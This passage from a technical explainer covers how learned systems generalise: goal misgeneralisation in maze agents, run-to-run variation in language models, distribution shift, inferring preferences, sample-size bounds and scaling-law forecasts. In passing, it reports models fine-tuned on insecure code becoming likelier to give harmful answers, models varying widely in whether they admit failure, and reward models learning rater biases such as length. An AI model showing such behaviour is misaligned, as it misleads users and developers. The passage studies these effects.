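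When the data fit more than one behaviour, the result depends on what the network and the training algorithm learn most easily, which is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach one object, or two in sequence, and tested them on 276 pairs.

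Brown and Young also found that the agents' choices were not random. They gave each object one score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach first more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the second goal was unrelated to them. To predict what an agent will do in a new situation, a checker may therefore need to know its whole training history.

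### Language models

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that large language models have the same problem, often in behaviour that the training reward doesn't measure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran the same reinforcement learning procedure 20 times on a small model. The task was to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a given value, and only correct answers earned a reward. The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of their failures that they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

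Tiny differences in rounding were enough to change how often the trained models admitted failure. With the seed fixed, the researchers changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which affects rounding but not the mathematical objective. The rate of admitting failure then ranged from 19% to 85%. The variation persisted in larger models, but their success at the task also varied more, which makes the comparison less clear.

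In a further experiment, the researchers taught models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question", but nothing in the prompt determined when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. The researchers then added one of two markers to every prompt and taught the models to use the phrase with one marker and omit it with the other. Halfway through training, all 20 models followed this rule perfectly, and 19 still did at the end. The phrase was the same in both experiments, so the difference came from how precisely the training examples specified when to use it.

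Feng and colleagues also reduced the variation in admitting failure by penalising models, on failed attempts, for moving away from their starting behaviour. This made the small models worse at the task, but the larger models they tested improved slightly.

A model can also switch between rival rules during a single training run. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models a few sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, while one that continues the pattern answers 4. A model with 32 billion parameters answered 81% of such questions correctly after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The training loss and the scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

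This affects later training too. Wen and colleagues trained different saved versions of a model on the same insecure code. Some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, and others became slightly less likely to do so. An engineer who adapts an existing model therefore can't assume that a new version will generalise like the previous one, even if the two versions have the same benchmark scores.

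Other results are more encouraging. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models diverged, then grew more similar again late in training. Smaller models never reached this later stage, and predictions of rare words converged more slowly than those of common ones. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a steady relationship between how strongly a model learns an undesirable behaviour in one subject area and how strongly it shows that behaviour in another. The relationship was about the same across model families and sizes. But it also held when the usual training settings changed, so an engineer could limit the spread of the behaviour only by also limiting what the model learned from the new data.

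More varied data can help even when they contain no example that separates the rival rules. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on sequences in which each word always had the same role, so that a model could either learn the general rule or memorise the words. When the test reversed the roles, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those trained with a larger vocabulary succeeded, probably because memorising becomes harder as the vocabulary grows and the rule stays the same. But the examples still fit both explanations, so which one a model learns depends on the training method and has to be tested.

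### Inputs outside the data

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) states that accuracy under new conditions cannot be guaranteed without an assumption that connects them to the training conditions. A common choice is the covariate shift assumption, under which some inputs may become more or less frequent, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same.

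The covariate shift assumption is not enough. The alarm example satisfies it, because high pressure always calls for an alarm at both sites, yet the pump rule fits the training data and fails at the new site. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) recounts a proof by Ben-David and colleagues that covariate shift remains insufficient even with one further condition, either that the model class contains a function that works well under both conditions or that the two input distributions are similar.

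A threshold model can fail in use even when the inputs are similar to those in training. Suppose the training readings are 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, all with the label 1, while the readings in use are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all with the label 0. No reading has two different labels, so covariate shift holds. Any threshold divides the two sets in nearly the same way, so thresholds can barely distinguish them. But the threshold that correctly labels every training reading 1 also labels every reading in use 1, so it gets all of those wrong.

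A stronger assumption does give a guarantee. Suppose the target stays the same, and no set of inputs is more than k times as likely in use as in training. If a model disagrees with the target on a share e of the training inputs, then it disagrees on at most

k × e

of the inputs in use. In the original pressure example, the interval from 0.26 to 0.74 was wrong on 2% of readings spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the readings in use are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, then k = 2 and the limit is 4%. If they all fall between 0.25 and 0.26, then k = 100 and the limit is 200%, which is useless. For the alarm, no finite k exists, because the new site has input pairs that never occurred in training.

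When the model class doesn't contain the target, the best model can also depend on how the inputs are distributed. The best threshold for evenly spread readings was 0.25, but if all the readings fell between 0.6 and 1, it would be wrong 62.5% of the time. A threshold of 1, which almost never outputs 1, would be wrong only 37.5% of the time. To know which threshold to choose, an engineer needs a sample of the new readings, which can be unlabelled. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem showing that, in situations of this kind, no amount of labelled training data can replace a sample of the inputs in use, even if no input is more than twice as likely in use as in training.

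One alternative is to have the model recognise unfamiliar inputs and refuse to classify them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is learnable. The learner sees only labelled examples of known classes, and must later classify new examples of those classes and flag everything else. Ordinary PAC learning can offer a guarantee that holds for every input distribution, but Fang and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for this task. If known and unknown inputs can overlap, the learner can't always tell them apart.

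Even without overlap, success depends on the model class and on which unknown inputs are possible. For fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer, detection is then learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The finite case is possible because, with enough data, every known input eventually appears and the learner can flag the rest. Digital inputs are always finite in number, but a small photograph already has far more possible versions than anyone could collect, so the theorem gives little practical reassurance. More usefully, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable for images when the unknown ones differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. They conclude that no single detector will work everywhere, so an engineer has to say which unfamiliar inputs a detector is meant to catch.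 (Detecting a shift during operation belongs with monitoring.)

### Learning from positive examples only

Sometimes the data contain only one of the two answers. A factory may have years of records from normal operation and none from a dangerous failure, or an ecologist may know where people have seen a species but not where it is absent. The risk is that a model can fit every example by always answering yes.

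Some classes are still learnable. If the target is an interval, the learner can choose the smallest interval that contains all the examples. It then never wrongly answers yes, and with 99 evenly distributed examples it misses 2% of the true cases on average. But if each case has two readings and the yes cases lie on one side of a straight line, the learner can't use this method, because many lines keep all the examples on one side and none of the regions they bound is the smallest.

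In Valiant's original definition of learnability, the learner received positive examples and could also ask whether a particular input was positive. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) shows that these questions let a learner find a straight boundary in any number of dimensions, which is impossible from positive examples alone in two or more dimensions. For an engineer, running a few chosen tests can therefore matter more than having a longer record of normal operation.

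Letting the learner ask questions isn't enough for every class. Suppose there are infinitely many inputs, and the correct answer is yes for all of them or for all but one. This class has a very low VC dimension, the usual measure of complexity, and is PAC learnable. But a learner that must never wrongly answer yes can't answer yes for any input it hasn't seen or asked about, because that input might be the exception.

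The other way to restore learnability is to assume more about the inputs. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) supposes that the learner also has samples from a reference distribution, without needing to know which of them are yes cases. If D(S) is the probability of a set of inputs S under the reference distribution and D\*(S) is its probability under the true one, the assumption is

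D\*(S) ≤ (1/σ) × D(S)^(1/q)

for some fixed numbers σ and q. In words, inputs that are rare in the reference distribution can't be too common in reality. With σ = 0.5 and q = 1, a set that makes up 1% of the reference distribution can make up at most 2% of the true one. With q = 2, the limit rises to 20%.

Almost no interesting class is learnable from positive examples in the worst case, according to an abstract in ACM's conference proceedings (2026). Under the smoothness assumption, every class with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable. This takes on the order of VC/ε² positive examples, where VC is that dimension and ε is the permitted error. But a factory can't use the theorem to check whether its reference data satisfy the assumption. If a dangerous failure produces readings that never occur in the reference data, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

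### Inferring what people want

In the examples so far, someone could in principle obtain a correct label for a disputed case. This is harder when the target is what a person wants, because nobody can observe a goal directly. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goals from their actions. It represents the goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation.

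Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that actions alone can't determine a person's reward function. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

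Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three different agents would do this:

| Agent | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Without goals | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

The same construction works for any behaviour in any number of situations. If whatever the person does has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, a rational agent behaves exactly like the person. So does an anti-rational agent with the rewards reversed, and so does an agent that ignores rewards and repeats the person's behaviour. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't tell which of the three agents the person was. But a machine that tried to help would serve tea to the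 rational agent and coffee to the anti-rational one, and would have no reason to serve either to the third.

The usual response to such ambiguity is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Describing the three agents above takes hardly any more information than that, whereas a realistic account of a person's goals and biases must also specify which actions were mistakes. The simplest explanations therefore include the absurd ones. Even if someone found the realistic account, its reversed version would be almost as short, because it adds only two minus signs. This part of the argument is less strict than the rest because program length depends on the programming language, though Armstrong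 and Mindermann argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

One measure of the harm this ambiguity could do is regret, the difference between the reward a person could have had and the reward they actually get. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever a machine does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half of the largest regret possible.

### When the assumed model of human choice is wrong

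In practice, researchers avoid this problem by assuming a particular planner. One common assumption is that people choose the best option. Another is Boltzmann rationality, under which people make mistakes, but costly mistakes are less likely than cheap ones. For a single choice between options A and B, it gives

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Real people don't follow such a formula exactly, so the important question is how much a wrong formula distorts the inferred reward.

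Skalse and Abate (2022) answer this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let f be the assumed planner and g the real one. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function that would make f produce the observed behaviour. Their result is that the wrong planner does no harm exactly when, for every true reward R,

g(R) = f(t(R))

where t changes the reward only in ways that don't matter. They use two standards for what matters. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best courses of action as the true one, and the stronger one requires it to rank all courses of action in the same order.

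Suppose someone values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and the true β is 2. They then choose tea 88% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that tea is worth 2 more than coffee. This is twice the true difference, but the error is harmless because doubling all rewards doesn't change their ranking.

Suppose the true β is 1, but coffee is at the front of the shelf, and the person chooses as if the front position added 1.5 to coffee's value. They take coffee 62% of the time. A learner that doesn't account for this effect infers that coffee is worth 0.5 more than tea, which reverses the true ranking. More observations of the same shelf would only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

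In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate replace the yes-or-no standard with a measured distance between rewards. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This result describes bad cases and doesn't show how large the error is for real people with typical biases. Still, a planner that predicts people's choices fairly accurately may give a badly wrong account of their goals.

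### How far the ambiguity can be reduced

One reply is that nobody needs to know the exact reward function, as long as the differences don't change the best action. Skalse and Abate show precisely which differences preserve the whole ranking. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Here Φ can assign any number to each situation, and γ is the factor by which rewards lose value with each step into the future. Over a whole sequence of steps, all the added terms cancel except the one for the starting situation, which is the same for every course of action.

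The remaining difference is redistribution, which shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while leaving the action's average reward unchanged. It also allows any change to the reward for an outcome that never happens. This weakens the reply, because two reward functions that are equivalent in one environment may conflict in another where such outcomes do happen. The reply doesn't apply to the anti-rational agent either, since reversing a reward function generally changes which actions are best.

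Another reply is to add assumptions about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann accept as unavoidable. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions specify which of a person's actions count as mistakes, and that can't be determined from behaviour alone. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, which suggests that people already share many of these assumptions. Some researchers have added particular biases to the planner, such as a tendency to give too much weight to the near future. Others try to learn the planner from data, which requires either cases where the person's goal is already known or some other assumption.

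A third option is to ask people directly. Developers of language models often have people compare two answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, whose formula is the one above with β = 1. Comparisons provide information about answers that people would never have written themselves. But a comparison is also a choice, so the method still relies on an assumed planner. If raters tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the reward model learns to reward length, just as the learner in the shelf example learned to value coffee.

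The comparisons also leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding the same number to every score is harmless, because it changes none of the predicted preferences. But *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same preference data gave different scores to identical answers, and that constant offsets could not explain all of the variation. The ten models shared most of their parameters and differed only in a final layer, so completely separate models might well have disagreed more.

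When a developer uses a reward model to train a language model, this uncertainty carries over to the language model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a reward doesn't fully specify the intended behaviour, what it reinforces depends on the behaviours in the training data and the tendencies of the model being trained. Some developers therefore write detailed scoring criteria to specify the intended behaviour more fully.

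Disagreement between reward models can at least warn a developer about unreliable scores. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses the standard deviation of the models' scores to identify answers unlike those in the training data, where the scores are less trustworthy. Disagreement can't reveal a bias in the ratings themselves, because every model trained on those ratings would learn it. To find such a bias, a developer needs comparisons in which quality and the suspected bias favour different answers, such as pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

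## Working out how many examples are needed

Even when the inputs carry the information and the data rule out rival rules, a small sample can leave a model with a large estimation error. Learning theory gives sample sizes that are large enough for any input distribution, but for neural networks they are usually far too large to be useful. Another approach is to train on small samples, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. This gives more realistic numbers, but the curve is not guaranteed to hold for larger samples.

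### A bound for a finite model class

The simplest case is a model class H with a finite number of models, written |H|. Suppose that the target is one of them, that the labels contain no mistakes, and that training returns a model that fits all n examples. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, sets out the standard proof that such a model is probably accurate. Call a model bad if its error is above ε. The proof limits the probability that any bad model fits all the examples:

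1. A bad model labels one random example correctly with a probability below 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so it labels all n correctly with a probability below (1 − ε)^n.
3. Because 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this probability is below e^(−εn).
4. There are at most |H| bad models. The probability that at least one of them fits everything can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most |H| × e^(−εn).
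5. Setting |H| × e^(−εn) ≤ δ, taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

With this many examples, the trained model has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the pressure sensor from the earlier example can output 1,000 different readings. There are then 500,500 possible intervals, and ln|H| is about 13.1. For an error of 1% and a confidence of 99%, the bound is (13.1 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 1,770 examples. Doubling the number of models would add only 69 examples, because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|.

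A neural network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each stores 16,000 bits, so it can compute at most 2^16,000 different functions. The natural logarithm of this number is about 11,090, so the same accuracy and confidence require about 1.1 million examples. For a network with 7 billion parameters of the same size, the formula gives about 8 trillion examples.

The second figure is only an upper limit on the number of examples needed, so it is of little use for estimating how many real networks need. The proof covers the case where training produces the worst model that fits the data, but real training methods are much more likely to produce some models than others. (PAC-Bayes bounds, which belong with the statistical bounds on a trained model, take this into account.) The bound must also hold for every input distribution, however artificial, which Diochnos describes as a weak spot of PAC learning.

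Nor would 8 trillion examples guarantee an error of 1%. The proof requires independent examples, and passages from the same document are not independent. It also requires clean labels and a target inside the model class. Without those last two conditions, Cuzzolin gives the agnostic bound

n ≥ 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/ε²

where ε is now the permitted gap between the trained model and the best model in the class. For the network with 1,000 parameters, this is about 222 million examples, 200 times as many as before. The reason is that one mistake no longer rules a model out. The learner has to estimate how often each model is wrong, and it takes many more examples to tell an error of 5% from one of 6%.

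### VC dimension

The finite bound depends on how precisely the computer stores the parameters. Moving from 16 to 32 bits nearly doubles the bound, even if the network behaves almost identically. If the parameters can be any real number, the bound is infinite. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension avoids this problem by counting the ways a class of models can label a set of inputs instead of counting the models.

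A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some model in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Thresholds can give a single reading either label, but they can't label the lower of two readings 1 and the higher 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals can label two readings in all four ways, but they can't label three readings 1, 0, 1 from left to right, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore 2.

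The functions from earlier that output 1 when sin(wx) is positive have an infinite VC dimension. Take the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Setting w = π gives all three the label 1. Adding 10π to w changes only the first label to 0, adding 100π changes only the second, and adding 1,000π changes only the third. With w = 101π, for example, the labels are 1, 0, 1. The same construction works for any number of inputs in this sequence, so for every way of labelling them, including at random, the class contains a function that fits.

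The central theorem is that a class of yes-or-no functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) calls this the fundamental theorem of PAC learning and credits it to Blumer and colleagues (1989). If the dimension is d and the target lies in the class, a sufficient number of examples is on the order of

(d × ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε

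A finite dimension helps because the number of labellings the model can produce then grows slowly with the number of examples. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 different readings, but intervals can produce only 5,051 of them. If the labels were random, a learner would almost never find an interval consistent with all 100.

The VC dimension of a neural network usually grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. For large networks, the resulting bounds are therefore also enormous, so using the VC dimension doesn't solve the problem of the 8 trillion examples.

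### The no-free-lunch theorem

Learning requires some restriction on the target, because no learning algorithm does well on every possible target. A counting argument proves this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem.

Suppose a component has ten yes-or-no inputs, so there are 1,024 possible input combinations, all equally likely. The training set contains the correct labels for 512 of them. If the target could be any function, 2^512 functions fit these labels, one for each way of filling in the other 512. For any unseen combination, half of these functions output 1 and half output 0, so whatever a model outputs is wrong for half of the possible targets. Averaged over all these targets, its error is therefore 50% on unseen combinations and 25% overall. For any algorithm, at least one target must give an error of 25% or more.

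The alarm with two inputs was a small example of this. For each missing pair, the alarm sounded under two of the four rules and not under the other two.

The same argument proves half of the theorem about VC dimension. If a class shatters 1,024 inputs, it contains every possible labelling of them, so 512 examples aren't enough for an algorithm that has to succeed on every member of the class. When the VC dimension is infinite, the class shatters sets of every size, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

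Learning is still possible in practice under the theorem, because its average gives equal weight to every function, and nearly all functions are patternless tables. There are 2^1,024 functions of ten yes-or-no inputs but fewer than 2^1,000 programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one function in 16 million has such a short program. Engineers rarely want a component to reproduce a patternless table. When the target is restricted, for instance to intervals, a modest sample is enough. One algorithm can also be better than another on the targets that occur in practice. The theorem does rule out the claim that an algorithm will learn *any* behaviour from limited data without assumptions about the target.

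### A learning problem that standard mathematics can't decide

For yes-or-no functions, the VC dimension determines whether a class is PAC learnable. Researchers hoped to find a similar measure for every kind of learning, but *Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues, 2019) showed that for some problems, learnability can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

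Their problem resembles choosing an advertisement for a website. Each advertisement interests a certain set of people, and the owner uses a sample of earlier visitors to choose the one most likely to interest the next visitor. In the abstract version, the visitors are real numbers between 0 and 1, and an unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many of them. The learner sees a sample and must name a finite set that will probably contain the next number. The same sample size must be enough for every distribution, whether it covers ten numbers or ten billion.

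This would be easy with whole numbers. After seeing m numbers, the learner names every whole number up to the largest one seen. This set is finite, and the probability that the next number is larger than all the previous ones is at most 1/(m + 1). The method fails for real numbers in their usual order, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive number.

A different order might help. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, the real numbers can be ordered so that the numbers before any given one can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Of any three numbers, one comes last in this order, and the other two both appear in its list. Whichever of those two is later in the list has only finitely many numbers before it there. So two of the three numbers always determine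 a finite set that contains the third.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that a learner exists if and only if some scheme of this kind exists, possibly one that uses more numbers. Such a scheme exists if and only if there are finitely many infinite sizes between the whole numbers and the real numbers. Gödel and Cohen had shown that the standard axioms (ZFC) can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, and the same is true of this weaker condition. The problem is learnable even if the hypothesis is false, provided the number of intermediate sizes is finite, so Reyzin simplifies when he writes in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, a commentary on the result, that the problem is learnable if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true.

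The result also shows that no measure like the VC dimension can cover every kind of learning if finitely many inputs and functions are enough to show that it has reached a given value. Such a measure would have the same value whether or not the problem was learnable.

It has little bearing on an engineering project, though. The learner in the proof is an arbitrary mathematical function, and the axiom of choice guarantees that the required ordering exists without providing a way to compute it. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, proves that no learner for this problem is Borel measurable, a broad condition that practically every explicitly described function meets, and concludes that the problem is better described as impossible than as undecidable. Hart also notes that the obstacle to the two-number scheme disappears if rational numbers replace real ones, and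 every number stored in the usual computer formats is rational. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, adds that the proof does not use information about which numbers are close to each other, although most learning methods do.

*A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the case may not arise in practice. Its purpose was to show that a definition of learnability can depend on which model of set theory one adopts.

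The same thing happens in another learning problem. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a class with a VC dimension of only 2. The learner sees only positive examples, must output a member of the class and may not make random choices. Whether it can succeed is independent of ZFC, although a learner that may choose at random provably can. This happens only when the set of possible inputs is extremely large. For any set of inputs whose members can be listed one by one, which includes everything a computer can store, the paper gives three conditions that determine whether the learner can succeed.

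*Find a witness or shatter* (2023) explains that some classes with a finite VC dimension are no longer learnable if the learner must be a computer program. If the program may output functions from outside the class, learning is possible exactly when an "effective" VC dimension is finite, meaning that for some number k, an algorithm can take any k + 1 inputs and produce a labelling that the class can't. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that no general procedure can decide whether a given task is learnable. A checker can still settle particular cases, and the bound above always applies to a finite class on a fixed computer. How long training takes belongs with the separate check on whether training finds a solution.

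### Fitting a learning curve

Since the theoretical bounds are so loose, engineers usually estimate the amount of data by experiment. They train the same kind of model on samples of increasing size, measure the test error each time and fit a formula to the results. A common choice is

error(n) = c + a × n^(−b)

Here c is the floor that the error approaches with unlimited data, and b determines how quickly it gets there.

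Suppose a model's test error is 21% with 1,000 examples, 13% with 4,000 and 9% with 16,000. The first fourfold increase in data reduced the error by 8 points and the second by 4, so the gain halves with each fourfold increase. That gives 4^b = 2, so b = 0.5. Further fourfold increases would reduce the error by 2 points, 1 point, half a point and so on, for a total of 4 points. The floor is therefore 9 − 4 = 5%. The predicted error is 7% with 64,000 examples and 6% with 256,000.

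We can't tell from these three results whether the formula is right, because its three unknown numbers were chosen to fit them exactly. The formula predicts an error of 7% with 64,000 examples, so a run of that size would test it.

The forecast is also very sensitive to small measurement errors. If the test set contains 5,000 cases, an error of 9% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The table shows what happens to the forecast if the third measurement is off by that amount:

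| Measured error with 16,000 examples | Estimated floor | Examples needed for a 6% error |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 3.2% | 74,000 |
| 9.0% | 5.0% | 256,000 |
| 9.4% | 6.5% | Impossible with any number |

The floor combines irreducible error, approximation error and any optimisation error that more data doesn't remove. A floor of 5% could mean that the inputs lack information or that the model class is too small. To distinguish these, an engineer has to vary the model as well as the amount of data.

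Researchers call a formula of this kind a scaling law when it relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. For language models, the best-known version is the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss in predicting the next piece of text, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. The other letters are constants to be fitted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the first term after the floor E as approximation error, which falls as the model grows, and the second as estimation error, which falls as the data grow. If either N or D is too small, increasing the other hardly helps.

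*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking a fit against pilot runs that were left out of it, and repeating runs with different random seeds. If the fit's errors show a steady trend, the slope or the floor may be changing. Even if the formula is right, uncertainty about the exponent makes the forecast less reliable the further it extends beyond the pilot runs.

### Curves that bend, stall or jump

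The formula assumes that more data always helps and that the gains steadily shrink. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested both assumptions on 265 tabular datasets, using many standard learning methods. About 14% of the learning curves violated at least one of them. The study counted only statistically significant violations, so the true share may be higher.

The result depended heavily on the method. Only 1.5% of the curves for decision trees were irregular, compared with 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Rescaling the inputs rarely solved the problem. Yan and colleagues describe three patterns that can mislead an engineer:

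- **Peaking:** the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. For one classical linear method, the peak is highest when the number of examples equals the number of inputs. Pilot runs just before the peak would suggest that more data is harmful.
- **Dipping:** the error falls at first, then rises and never recovers, even with unlimited data. Early runs make the method look better than it will be.
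- **Phase transition:** the error drops suddenly after a period of little progress. A flat curve in the pilot runs therefore doesn't prove that the task is hopeless.

The usual formulas fitted irregular curves much less well. Even for choosing between learning methods, extrapolating their curves often works no better than picking the method with the lowest error in the largest run so far.

### How well forecasts hold for large models

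Recent forecasts of the training objective itself have been accurate far beyond the runs used to fit them. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-physics data, then predicted the loss of five larger ones. The largest used 113 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. *InfoLaw* (2026) also accounts for the quality of the training text and how often it repeats. For language models with up to 7 billion parameters, including some trained on new mixtures of text, its predictions were off by 0.15% on average and 0.96% at most.

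The choice of formula can make a large difference. The Chinchilla law adds the effects of model size and data, so the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two interact, and raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

They fitted both laws to two collections of training runs and predicted runs with larger models and more data than any in the fit. They then repeated this using only the cheaper runs, which varied either the data for the smallest models or the model size for the smallest amounts of data. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss:

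| Runs used for the fit | Chinchilla law | Skaling law |
|---|---|---|
| First collection, all runs | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| First collection, cheap runs only | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| Second collection, all runs | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Second collection, cheap runs only | 14.6% | 1.2% |

The Chinchilla law was accurate within the range of the runs used to fit it, with an average error of about 0.8% when fitted to all of them. But a good fit inside that range is little evidence of accuracy outside it.

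These percentages can also make forecasts look better than they are, because much of the loss may be a floor that no model can get below. Suppose the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7. An error of 2% is then 0.04, which is 13% of the part that training can reduce. If the law's exponent for computation is 0.1, reducing the loss by that amount takes about four times as much computation, so a forecast that is close on the loss can be badly wrong about the computation needed.

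Small pilot runs also need careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with as few as 4 million parameters, trying different settings such as the learning rate. With 4 settings per model size they saw no scaling law, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Smaller models were more sensitive to these settings, so poorly tuned small runs can hide a scaling law.

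Even then, the estimated floor was unreliable. The researchers compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The fits agreed closely near the data but gave very different floors. This affected a comparison of two network designs that differ in where they rescale their internal values. The design that performed worse in the experiments was predicted to overtake the other at larger sizes if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. A floor extrapolated from small runs is therefore weak evidence about the irreducible error.

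### Forecasting success at a task

An engineer usually needs to know how often a component will complete a particular task rather than its loss, and this is harder to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results for 46 language-model tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. The pattern for a task could also depend on the experiment. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that differed in the number of answer choices and other details.

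Some jumps come from the way the task is scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent and a model gets each one right 50% of the time, it solves 0.1% of such tasks. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Steady progress on the steps then looks like a sudden new ability. Scoring each step separately would show the progress earlier, but Lourie, Hu and Cho note that some jumps remain under other measures.

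Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They predict accuracy directly from the amount of computation C:

−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tasks, they first adjusted the accuracy so that guessing scores zero. On 12 well-known benchmarks, they predicted the accuracy of models that used up to 6.7 times as much computation as those in the fit. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6.

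These results don't contradict the 39% figure, because the conditions were easier. The researchers used one training method with a fixed ratio of data to model size, and extrapolated over a fairly short distance. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the formula can't predict when a model still scoring at chance will begin to succeed.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, train a neural network to continue the curves instead of choosing a formula. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But this replaces the assumption that the formula fits with the assumption that the new curve will resemble those in the training set. An engineer who relies on either kind of forecast should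 test it on the actual task, using a held-out run that is as far beyond the fitted runs as the final model will be beyond the largest pilot.

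## Choosing a network that can represent the target system

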